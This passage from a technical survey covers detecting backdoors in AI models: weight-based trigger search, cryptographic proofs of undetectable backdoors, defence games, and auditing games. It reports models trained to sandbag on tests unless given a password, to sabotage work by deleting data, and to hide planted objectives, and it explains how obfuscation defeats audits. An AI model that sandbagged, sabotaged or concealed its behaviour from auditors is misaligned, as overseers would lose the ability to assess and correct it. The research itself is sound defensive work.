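Goel and colleagues' adapter had to name a secret code without trying any out, and it found none of 100. Shen and colleagues' models get feedback on every guess, so their training is also a search for the trigger. This search depends on knowing the bad behaviour in advance and on a short trigger that works with almost any request. The model must also guess well at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

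### One word of a trigger from the weights

All these methods for language models run the suspect model. Khilar instead compares its weights with those of a trusted version. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method calculates

*z*(*k*) = (‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖ − *μ*ₖ) / *s*ₖ

Here Δ*W* is the difference between the two models' weights in one layer, and *x*ₖ is the vector that the layer typically receives for that token. The length ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖ measures how much the change in weights affects the layer's output for the token. Further training always affects some tokens more than others, so the trigger does not stand out by length alone. The method therefore subtracts the average length *μ*ₖ for harmlessly trained versions and divides the result by their standard deviation *s*ₖ.

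For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted toward the main result. These models contained only six different triggers, and both base models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters. Khilar expects an auditor to complete the phrase within minutes by testing obvious continuations. That seems optimistic for "Quartz ledger", but knowing one word makes any search much shorter.

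This is more than general-purpose language models have managed by reading weights, but the auditor needs the original base model and about six clean versions of it. Khilar also tested attackers who knew how the method worked, and some defeated it without weakening their backdoors. The high score is a side effect of training the trigger into the model, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values.

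### Estimating the chance of a rare output

An auditor who can't find a trigger may still be able to estimate how often the hidden behaviour would occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) test methods for estimating the probability that a model produces a particular output when its input comes from a known distribution. Their models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the outputs were single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to observe most of these outputs even once. The researchers ran the models about 4.3 billion times to get the true probabilities.

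One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs likely to produce the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the only input that produces the output has a probability of one in a million, and the method draws it one time in ten. Each success then counts as 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, and since a tenth of the draws succeed, the estimated probability of the output is 10⁻⁶. This was the more accurate approach in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it has to find examples of the output, so it is likely to fail wherever trigger search fails.

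The other approach extrapolates from ordinary activations and needs no example of the rare output. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each final activation vector into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The resulting probability estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and in real models they often are not.

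Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Without an adjustment, importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method works on activations and approaches the rare output in stages. For example, it can split a one-in-a-billion chance into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. It was more accurate than the pairing method for two of the three models and about as accurate for the third. The pairing method tends to overestimate, which makes it the better choice when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

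These estimates are still far from what a backdoor audit needs. The chance that a random 64-bit string is one of 16 secrets is about 10⁻¹⁸, a billion times smaller than anything in these tests. The estimate also depends on the chosen input distribution, since a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text is certain to appear when an attacker types it. Estimation may be more useful to a developer, who could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output without first finding an input that causes it.

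### What the training data would add

Access to the training data would make some of these searches unnecessary. The secret strings appear in their networks' training examples, labelled as secrets, and a poisoned language model's training data contains its trigger alongside the bad behaviour many times. An auditor could search the data for phrases that appear with unusual answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers a small part of this evidence from the model itself.

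The auditor would still need to know which other inputs have the same effect. The researchers behind the secret strings suggest giving their reader both the weights and the secrets, and having it predict which other strings the network would accept. Knowledge of training might also help with estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents sampling-free estimates for networks with random weights, and the secret-string researchers cite it for the claim that similar methods for trained networks would require access to the training process.

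All of this assumes that the training data is complete and genuine. A supplier who planted a backdoor could have removed the poisoned examples before handing over the data, or changed the weights after training. The auditor would then have to show that the data produces the model, either by repeating the training or by using reliable records of it.

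## What cryptography proves about undetectable changes

Repeating the training does not always expose a backdoor. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some simple networks a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. An auditor who reran the training with the same data and the same random numbers would get the same backdoored network. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test of the weights could distinguish this network from a clean one.

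The proof that finding a trigger is NP-hard concerns only the hardest networks, but an attacker needs a reliable way to produce networks that are hard to examine. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) explains that cryptographers therefore need problems that are hard for randomly generated cases, not just for the worst ones. The most basic such problem is inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on random inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the theorems are conditional on their existence.

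In these theorems, an algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A probability is "negligible" if it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that size.

### Why no obfuscator can hide every program

The most ambitious aim of obfuscation is a program that people can run but from which they learn nothing beyond its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator *O* turns a program *C* into a program *O*(*C*) that computes the same function and is not much larger or slower. Suppose an efficient algorithm *A* reads the obfuscated program and answers a yes-or-no question about it. There must then be an efficient algorithm *S* that does almost as well when it knows only the size of *C* and its answers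 to chosen inputs:

| Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = yes] − Pr[*S* = yes] | is negligible

If such an obfuscator existed for neural networks, white-box access to an obfuscated network would be worth no more than black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs that share two long secret strings, α and β. Program *C* outputs β when its input is α and 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

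Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give *C* to *D* and get a 1. If *C* were a decoy that always outputs 0, *D* would output 0, so a single run distinguishes *C* from the decoy. Someone with only black-box access cannot do this, because they have no code for *C* to give to *D*, and *C* outputs 0 on everything they are likely to try. If α has 100 bits, each guess has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being right.

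Barak and colleagues got the same result for a single program by combining *C* and *D* into one program with an extra input that selects between them. Circuits required more work because, like most neural networks, they take inputs of a fixed size, and an obfuscated *C* might be too large to fit into *D*'s input.

The theorem does not settle whether a particular program can be hidden. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, but show that similar ones exist even among constant-depth threshold circuits if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard. These circuits are essentially shallow neural networks whose units output 0 or 1. In the most extreme counterexamples, anyone with a program that computes the same function can efficiently reconstruct the original source code.

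Other programs can be hidden, such as those that output 1 on a single secret input. Barak and colleagues mention earlier constructions that amount to a form of obfuscation for these programs. Jane Street's network is close to such a program, and Alex could not read its phrase from its parts.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator only has to make equivalent programs look alike. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ have the same size and give the same output for every input, then for every efficient algorithm *A*

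| Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = yes] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = yes] | is negligible

If someone applied such an obfuscator to one of the two versions of the two-unit network, which had different weights but the same outputs, it would be infeasible to tell which version they had started from. The obfuscator would hide reordering, rescaling and every other difference between equal-sized programs that compute the same function.

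Indistinguishability obfuscation would not necessarily hide anything about the function a network computes. A clean network and a backdoored one compute different functions, so the definition does not promise that their obfuscated versions look alike. Obfuscation also cannot hide a secret that anyone can read from every program that computes the function. For example, if anyone can reconstruct a program's source code from any program that computes the same function, the obfuscated version would still reveal that source code.

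With unlimited time, indistinguishability obfuscation is easy. The obfuscator lists all programs of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. This output is a canonical form, like the one for the two-unit network, so it shows no sign of how the program was originally written. Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is hard, but Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

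An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, despite its seemingly weak definition, hides as much as any other obfuscator could, as long as the program is first padded to a suitable size. Suppose some other method hides a secret in a program. Running the indistinguishability obfuscator on that method's output cannot reveal the secret, since anyone with that output could run the obfuscator themselves. Running it on the padded original gives a result that looks the same, because the two programs are equivalent, so that result hides the secret too.

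Barak and colleagues point out that a watermark cannot survive efficient indistinguishability obfuscation if it leaves a program's function exactly unchanged, because the marked and unmarked programs are equivalent and look alike once obfuscated. Fingerprints taken from a model's weights would not help establish ownership either, because the obfuscated weights would reveal nothing about the model's origin beyond what its function already reveals.

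### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. The change can be different for each application or the same for all of them, and nobody without the key is supposed to be able to find it.

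A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if this holds even when the algorithm can also read the model's weights and architecture.

| Theorem | Models it covers | What the auditor has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
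| Same paper | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Same paper | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse signals are hard to find in random data |
| Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) | Deep networks obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The theorem in the top row covers every training method. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so the backdoored model also passes any accuracy test. The backdoor is non-replicable as well, so seeing many altered applications does not help an observer make new ones.

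Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the weights, so that person may still recognise that it exists. But even that person cannot efficiently find an input that triggers it. Alex would have been in this position if Jane Street had chosen a long random phrase.

The white-box theorems in the next two rows are stronger but cover far fewer models. A network with random Fourier features has one hidden layer of cosine units. Their incoming weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights. The random ReLU networks are similar. In both cases, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient test that detected this, whether from singular values or any other property of the weights, would solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

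These backdoors are replicable, so an observer who compares one altered input with its original learns how to alter any other. The hidden layers of most networks in use are trained too, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive that training.

However, further training does not reliably remove every backdoor. The researchers prove that any network has an equivalent version, of similar size and with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting weights, so a client who retrained such a network would get the same network back.

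### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated deep network

Goldwasser and colleagues note that the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak to give white-box undetectability on its own. It covers only programs that compute the same function, and a backdoored model computes a different function from a clean one.

Kalavasis and colleagues got around this by changing the standard of comparison. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", an honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. The company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a dishonest company can produce a backdoored network that no efficient algorithm, even given all the weights, can distinguish from the pipeline's output. The backdoor is also non-replicable.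 They extend the idea to language models under an additional assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text.

The theorem does not make a backdoored network look like an ordinary trained one, so an auditor could presumably see that a network had been obfuscated. But the auditor could not tell whether the obfuscation protects a trade secret or a backdoor. Regulators could refuse obfuscated networks or ask for the unobfuscated version, though they would then need evidence that the two versions match. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

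### Checking one input when it arrives

In all these theorems, the auditor has to judge the whole model without knowing which input will matter. A monitor has an easier task because it only has to decide whether each input it receives, such as a loan application, triggers a backdoor.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls these two tasks static and dynamic detection. Its "static" detection is broader than static analysis, because the auditor may also run the model on any number of inputs. Dynamic detection differs in that the monitor is given the suspicious input and does not have to find it.

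Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied the monitor's task as a game. An attacker and a defender agree on a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, whose outputs are 0 or 1. The game then has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function *f* from the class and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
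2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It has to give a different answer from *f* at *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh ordinary input, or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender examines the function and the input, and either accepts or rejects.

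The defender should accept the original function and reject the backdoored one. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker's main handicap is that the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen *f*. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, the defender could do no better than guess, even for very simple functions. Take functions that output 1 for a single code and 0 for all others. The attacker could choose an *f* whose code is the trigger and an *f*\* with some other random code. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function with a random code and an unrelated input that gives 0, so it could not tell which function it had.

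### The voting defence

If the defender could predict the original function's answer to an input, a different answer from the function it was given would mean that the input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues' defender makes this prediction by learning a new function from examples.

The defender draws a limited number of random inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. A backdoored function could get a few labels wrong, but it matches the original on nearly all ordinary inputs, so most small samples contain no wrong labels. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the given function's output on the suspicious input, the defender rejects.

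The sample must be small enough to avoid wrong labels but large enough to learn from. The number of examples needed to learn depends on the VC dimension of the class, written *d*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of answers is produced by some function in the class. For example, functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either answer, but for two numbers no threshold gives the smaller one a 1 and the larger one a 0.

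Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence, whenever it is better than guessing, lies between

1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoored function differs from the original on at most one input in 100,000. If the defender draws samples of 20,000 examples, each has at most a 20% chance of containing a wrong label. A learner with that many examples has an error rate of at most about 0.5%. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

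The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker flips only the answer at the trigger. The other answers don't reveal what that answer should have been, so no amount of computation helps the defender.

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is close to its number of parameters. The secret 64-bit strings described earlier make up about one in 10¹⁸ of all strings. For a yes-or-no network with a trillion parameters and a trigger that rare, the formula would give a confidence above 99.99%. A rarer trigger is much harder to find but easier to flag when it arrives. However, the formula leaves out the amount of computation needed, and the learning method used in the proof takes exponential time.

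### When the defender has limited time

If ε is small enough, the voting defence can be made efficient for every class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that an efficient algorithm can use random examples to find a function that is probably right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved the result by replacing the slow learner in the earlier proof with such an algorithm and leaving the voting unchanged.

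A class of functions can be efficient to defend but not to learn, at least in a model where all programs can consult a shared random function. One example is a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot swap one for another without changing more outputs than the rules allow. The example is artificial, and the researchers have not yet found a natural class with this property.

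If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors noticeably better than by guessing on the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even when the defender has the full circuit and the single input on which the backdoored circuit differs from the original.

The argument begins with a circuit whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. It then compares four situations, each of which looks like the one before:

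1. The defender receives the obfuscated original circuit and an ordinary input.
2. The defender receives the same circuit and the trigger. Nothing has changed, because the trigger is also a random input.
3. The circuit now stores its answer for the trigger separately and keeps a reduced key for the rest. It still computes the same function, so indistinguishability obfuscation hides the change.
4. The stored answer is now the wrong one. The reduced key gives no information about the right answer, so the defender cannot tell.

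The first situation is the honest case in the game, and the last is the backdoored case. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win, because ε is only 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of *n* bits. The circuit contains all the evidence, but no efficient method can extract it. A defender who also had the full key could calculate the right answer.

### Why decision trees are easier to defend than to learn

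A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an answer when it reaches a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf that takes *k* different tests to reach.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in the original tree and after *b* questions in the backdoored one. The trees give different answers at these leaves, so they disagree on every input that reaches both, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. They may disagree on at most a fraction ε, so a rare backdoor requires a deep leaf in at least one tree. The leaf in the original tree is unlikely to be deep, because the trigger is a random input and random inputs seldom reach deep leaves in a small tree.

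The defender can count the questions each input takes to reach a leaf. Suppose the trees have up to 100 leaves and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰. At least 99% of random inputs reach a leaf of the original tree within 13 questions. A trigger among those inputs takes at least 17 questions in the backdoored tree. A defender who rejects every input that takes 14 or more questions therefore wins at least 99% of the time.

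This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other examples. Learning a tree always takes many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method that learns these trees from random examples alone. They call such a check a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer.

Extending the idea to other programs is difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats a check that monitors every part of a formula and flags any input producing an unusual combination of values. His formula gives a changed answer for only one input, the trigger, but on random inputs each possible combination of values occurs at every gate at least one time in eight. The formula can be rewritten, without changing its function, so that one part is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Whether a monitor works can therefore depend on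 how the formula is written, and a defender might need to rewrite a formula before monitoring it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Another response to undetectable backdoors is to neutralise any backdoor that may exist. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compared this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without the need to detect them first.

The 2022 paper includes one such method. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the true answers vary smoothly and the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

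Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who wants a wrong answer for one chosen input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Their methods therefore query the model at random points across the whole range of inputs, where most of its answers have to be right.

Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x* + 1 and a backdoor makes the model output 100 at *x* = 5. A user who knows only that the rule is a straight line can query the model at two random points, such as *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. The model outputs 3 and 5, and the line through (1, 3) and (2, 5) gives the correct value of 11 at *x* = 5. The user repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs don't change the result.

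The method magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 2.9 and 5.1, the line would have given 11.7, so errors of 0.1 would have become an error of 0.7. For a rule with *n* inputs, the basic theorem requires the model to be about 20*n* times as accurate at most points as the user needs at the chosen point. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true answers is harmless, and it prevents an attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down. As *n* grows, the basic method needs no more questions, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes more data.

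A similar method works for polynomials. For some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, a defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each from trusted data. The attacker's choices have practically no influence on the final model.

All these methods need only black-box access, and a user can check the suspect model's overall accuracy with a modest number of trusted examples. Their security depends on the true answers being close to a line, a polynomial or another suitable function. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the right answers to arbitrary chatbot questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

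The assumptions behind the 2024 methods are almost the reverse of those in the backdoor game. The attacker chooses the input but not the right answers, which come from nature, whereas in the game the attacker chooses the original function and the input is random. The 2024 methods also guarantee less. Their answers are accurate on average and almost independent of any backdoor, while the defender in the game has to work out the original answer for one particular input.

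### From constructed networks to trained ones

An existence theorem shows that someone can build a certain kind of network. Whether this should worry an auditor depends on how the audited network was made.

The black-box theorem covers any classifier, and it applies fairly directly to a dishonest supplier, who can build a network deliberately. Testing a model only through its answers cannot rule out the kind of backdoor the theorem describes. The white-box theorems are harder to apply because they cover networks with random hidden layers or networks that someone has openly obfuscated. They do not guarantee that an attacker can make a backdoored language model look like an ordinarily trained one. Trigger searches have succeeded on many backdoored language models, but this does not contradict the theorems, because nobody had hidden those backdoors cryptographically.

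ARC is more interested in models that nobody has tampered with. It studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model would behave well during training and badly once it detected signs that training was over. Those signs correspond to the backdoor's trigger, and the training process to the attacker.

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit in the proof. It still takes the theorem as a warning, because a trained network can be obscure in a looser sense even if nobody meant to obscure it, and a monitor for deceptive behaviour could then fail for similar reasons. This is an argument by analogy, and today's networks may be hard to read because good tools are lacking, whereas the theorem covers every efficient tool anyone could invent.

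The encouraging results do not transfer directly to deceptive models either. The voting defence works because the trigger is random and the newly learned functions are unlikely to contain the same fault. A deceptive model would instead recognise its own triggers by reasoning about its situation. If ordinary training produced that behaviour once, training new models on the first one's answers might produce it again. ARC therefore places more hope in mechanistic defences, although there are very few examples of these, one being the depth check for decision trees.

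Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. ARC compares this to having the secret key in the circuit proof, which would make detection easy. It is not yet known whether training records would help as much with a real network, where no single item serves as the key.

Any proof of honest training given to an outside client must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that they were drawn fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. Proving the whole training run would take the supplier considerably more computation than the training. The approach suits clients who specify the training method and only need someone else's computers, but it is much harder to apply when the client relies on the supplier's expertise to choose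 the method.

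## Auditing a model someone may have disguised

Clients seldom get proof that a supplier trained a model honestly, so an auditor usually has to judge the finished model. With most tools, the auditor must first calibrate the tool on models whose hidden behaviour they already know, then apply it to the suspect model. Merrill and Medley (2026) point out in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* that many published descriptions of such tools leave out who controls the weights between these two steps.

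The risk that a model has been disguised depends on who could have changed it. A developer that tests its own model before release has the weights the whole time, and mainly worries that training produced something nobody intended. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model also keeps the weights, so a hostile customer can send it harmful training data but cannot edit the model directly. A hospital that downloads a model from an unfamiliar firm is much worse off, because the firm could have changed the weights in any way before delivery. If the firm runs the model on its own computers, it can also replace the model after the audit.

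Most audit tools suit the developer and the fine-tuning company better than the hospital, because they assume that nobody has tampered with the weights to defeat them. Merrill and Medley suspect any tool that relies on a model's internal states could fail against a supplier who controls the weights, though they tested only one tool. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by calibrating the tool on the delivered weights, but the supplier prepared those weights and may have trained the model in ways that distort the calibration.

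### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | That the model misbehaves on a particular input | Its behaviour on inputs nobody tried |
| Activations | Which internal patterns accompany an answer | Whether a pattern means the same in this model as in others |
| Weights | Limits that hold for every input, kinship with a known model, and the effect of further training | What most of the weights do |
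| Training records | What the training data rewarded, including phrases paired with odd answers | Whether the records are complete and belong to this model |

Whatever access an auditor has to a model, finding no problem is weaker evidence than finding one. An auditor who can only query the model cannot rule out the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable from outside. Even access to the weights may not be enough if someone has openly obfuscated them.

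Query access varies widely. On a chat website, the auditor can write only the user's messages. Some services also let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Someone who runs the model can also give it raw text with no conversation around it, or have it write the user's side of the conversation. These all count as black-box access, but many commercial services do not offer all of them.

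An auditor who has a model's weights can read them, but can also put the network into a canonical form to compare it with a suspected original, or train the model a little to see how it changes.

### Games with a planted answer

An auditor who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the model is clean or the audit missed something. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

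The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. Three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries. This is consistent with access mattering, but four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill.

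Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes a language model that plays the auditor, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting activations. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking elsewhere. When the researchers ran many of these agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The tools for inspecting activations and for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

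### Models that hold back on tests

Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A sandbagging model might, for example, seem too weak to help with a cyberattack and so be released with fewer safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

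A blue team of three or four people received all five models with their weights. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

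The blue team made two opposite mistakes in the first phase. Cedar had learned to answer as a much smaller model would, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a copy of the small, harmless model the team used as its trusted reference. The red team had made it look larger by adding layers that pass their input on unchanged. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected it to do better than the reference. The rules required at least 90% confidence for a winning accusation, so the team probably overstated its certainty.

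Prompting hurt the audit most. The team tried many prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. But some honest models improved more than Cedar, and the team never found a way to tell which improvements were signs of sandbagging.

Activations gave a better signal. The blue team used linear probes, which are simple formulas that score a model's activations. The team fitted each probe to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from its activations when it was told to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar consistently high scores on many tests. But they also responded to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team did not trust them enough to accuse Cedar. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to evade such probes, so a hostile supplier's model could be harder to catch.

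Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Oak sandbagged only on a hacking test, and the team ran out of time before trying the method there. In a later trial, one demonstration raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on difficult science questions, so improvement does not prove sandbagging.

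An auditor may not need to prove that anybody meant to hide an ability. If a little training brings out a dangerous one, the model needs safeguards for it either way. This makes training access especially valuable, since the language models in *WeightBench* could not tell a blocked ability from a missing one by reading weights. However, both sandbagging models used passwords, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities might be harder to bring out in models that sandbag for other reasons.

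### Saboteurs that do not hide

Audits do much better when the model does not try to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade an audit. One researcher, Sam Bowman, had two hours to pick them out from a group that also contained two harmless models. He worked from about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had already held with each model or group of models under test, and classified all five correctly.

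The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, including some in which the model openly stated its intention to sabotage. But its overall reports omitted these conversations, and its average scores did not separate the two from the harmless models, which also misbehaved at times. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Averages can hide rare behaviour, so an auditor who receives only summary scores from a supplier could miss a saboteur even when it has stated its intention.

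### Thirteen sets of tools compared

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

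The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for every model and tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
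|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from given first words, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations with a standard automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

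The three best tools give the auditing agent only text, but they need the fuller query access. They seem to work by getting the model to reveal what it was trained on, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When one of the three tools had this model write the user's messages, it invented users who worked there, and the agent then tested how it treated such users. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it. None of the tools that used activations helped.

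Activation tools did help with some models. One model expressed doubts about nearly any law to regulate AI. The agent noticed this in only one of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in eight attempts when it was shown sparse dictionary patterns in the model's activations, which were related to regulation and government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Having the model continue raw text worked slightly better, succeeding in 15.

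The advantage depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor does not know which of these groups a suspect model resembles, so a tool's average over all 56 models is an uncertain guide to how well it will work.

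Some of the failures came from how the agent used its tools. In two thirds of the attempts in which it could continue raw text without a helper, it never did so. In another case, the suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems, and its activation patterns pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

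AuditBench also makes the auditor's task easier by not penalising false accusations. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right. The blue team at the UK institute lost largely because it made false accusations.

Neither study included a purely static tool. Astra's weight-only audits, which used other models, sometimes identified the altered model but never described its hidden behaviour. The AuditBench agent, however, scored only if it described the hidden behaviour.

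### Adapters that make a model describe itself

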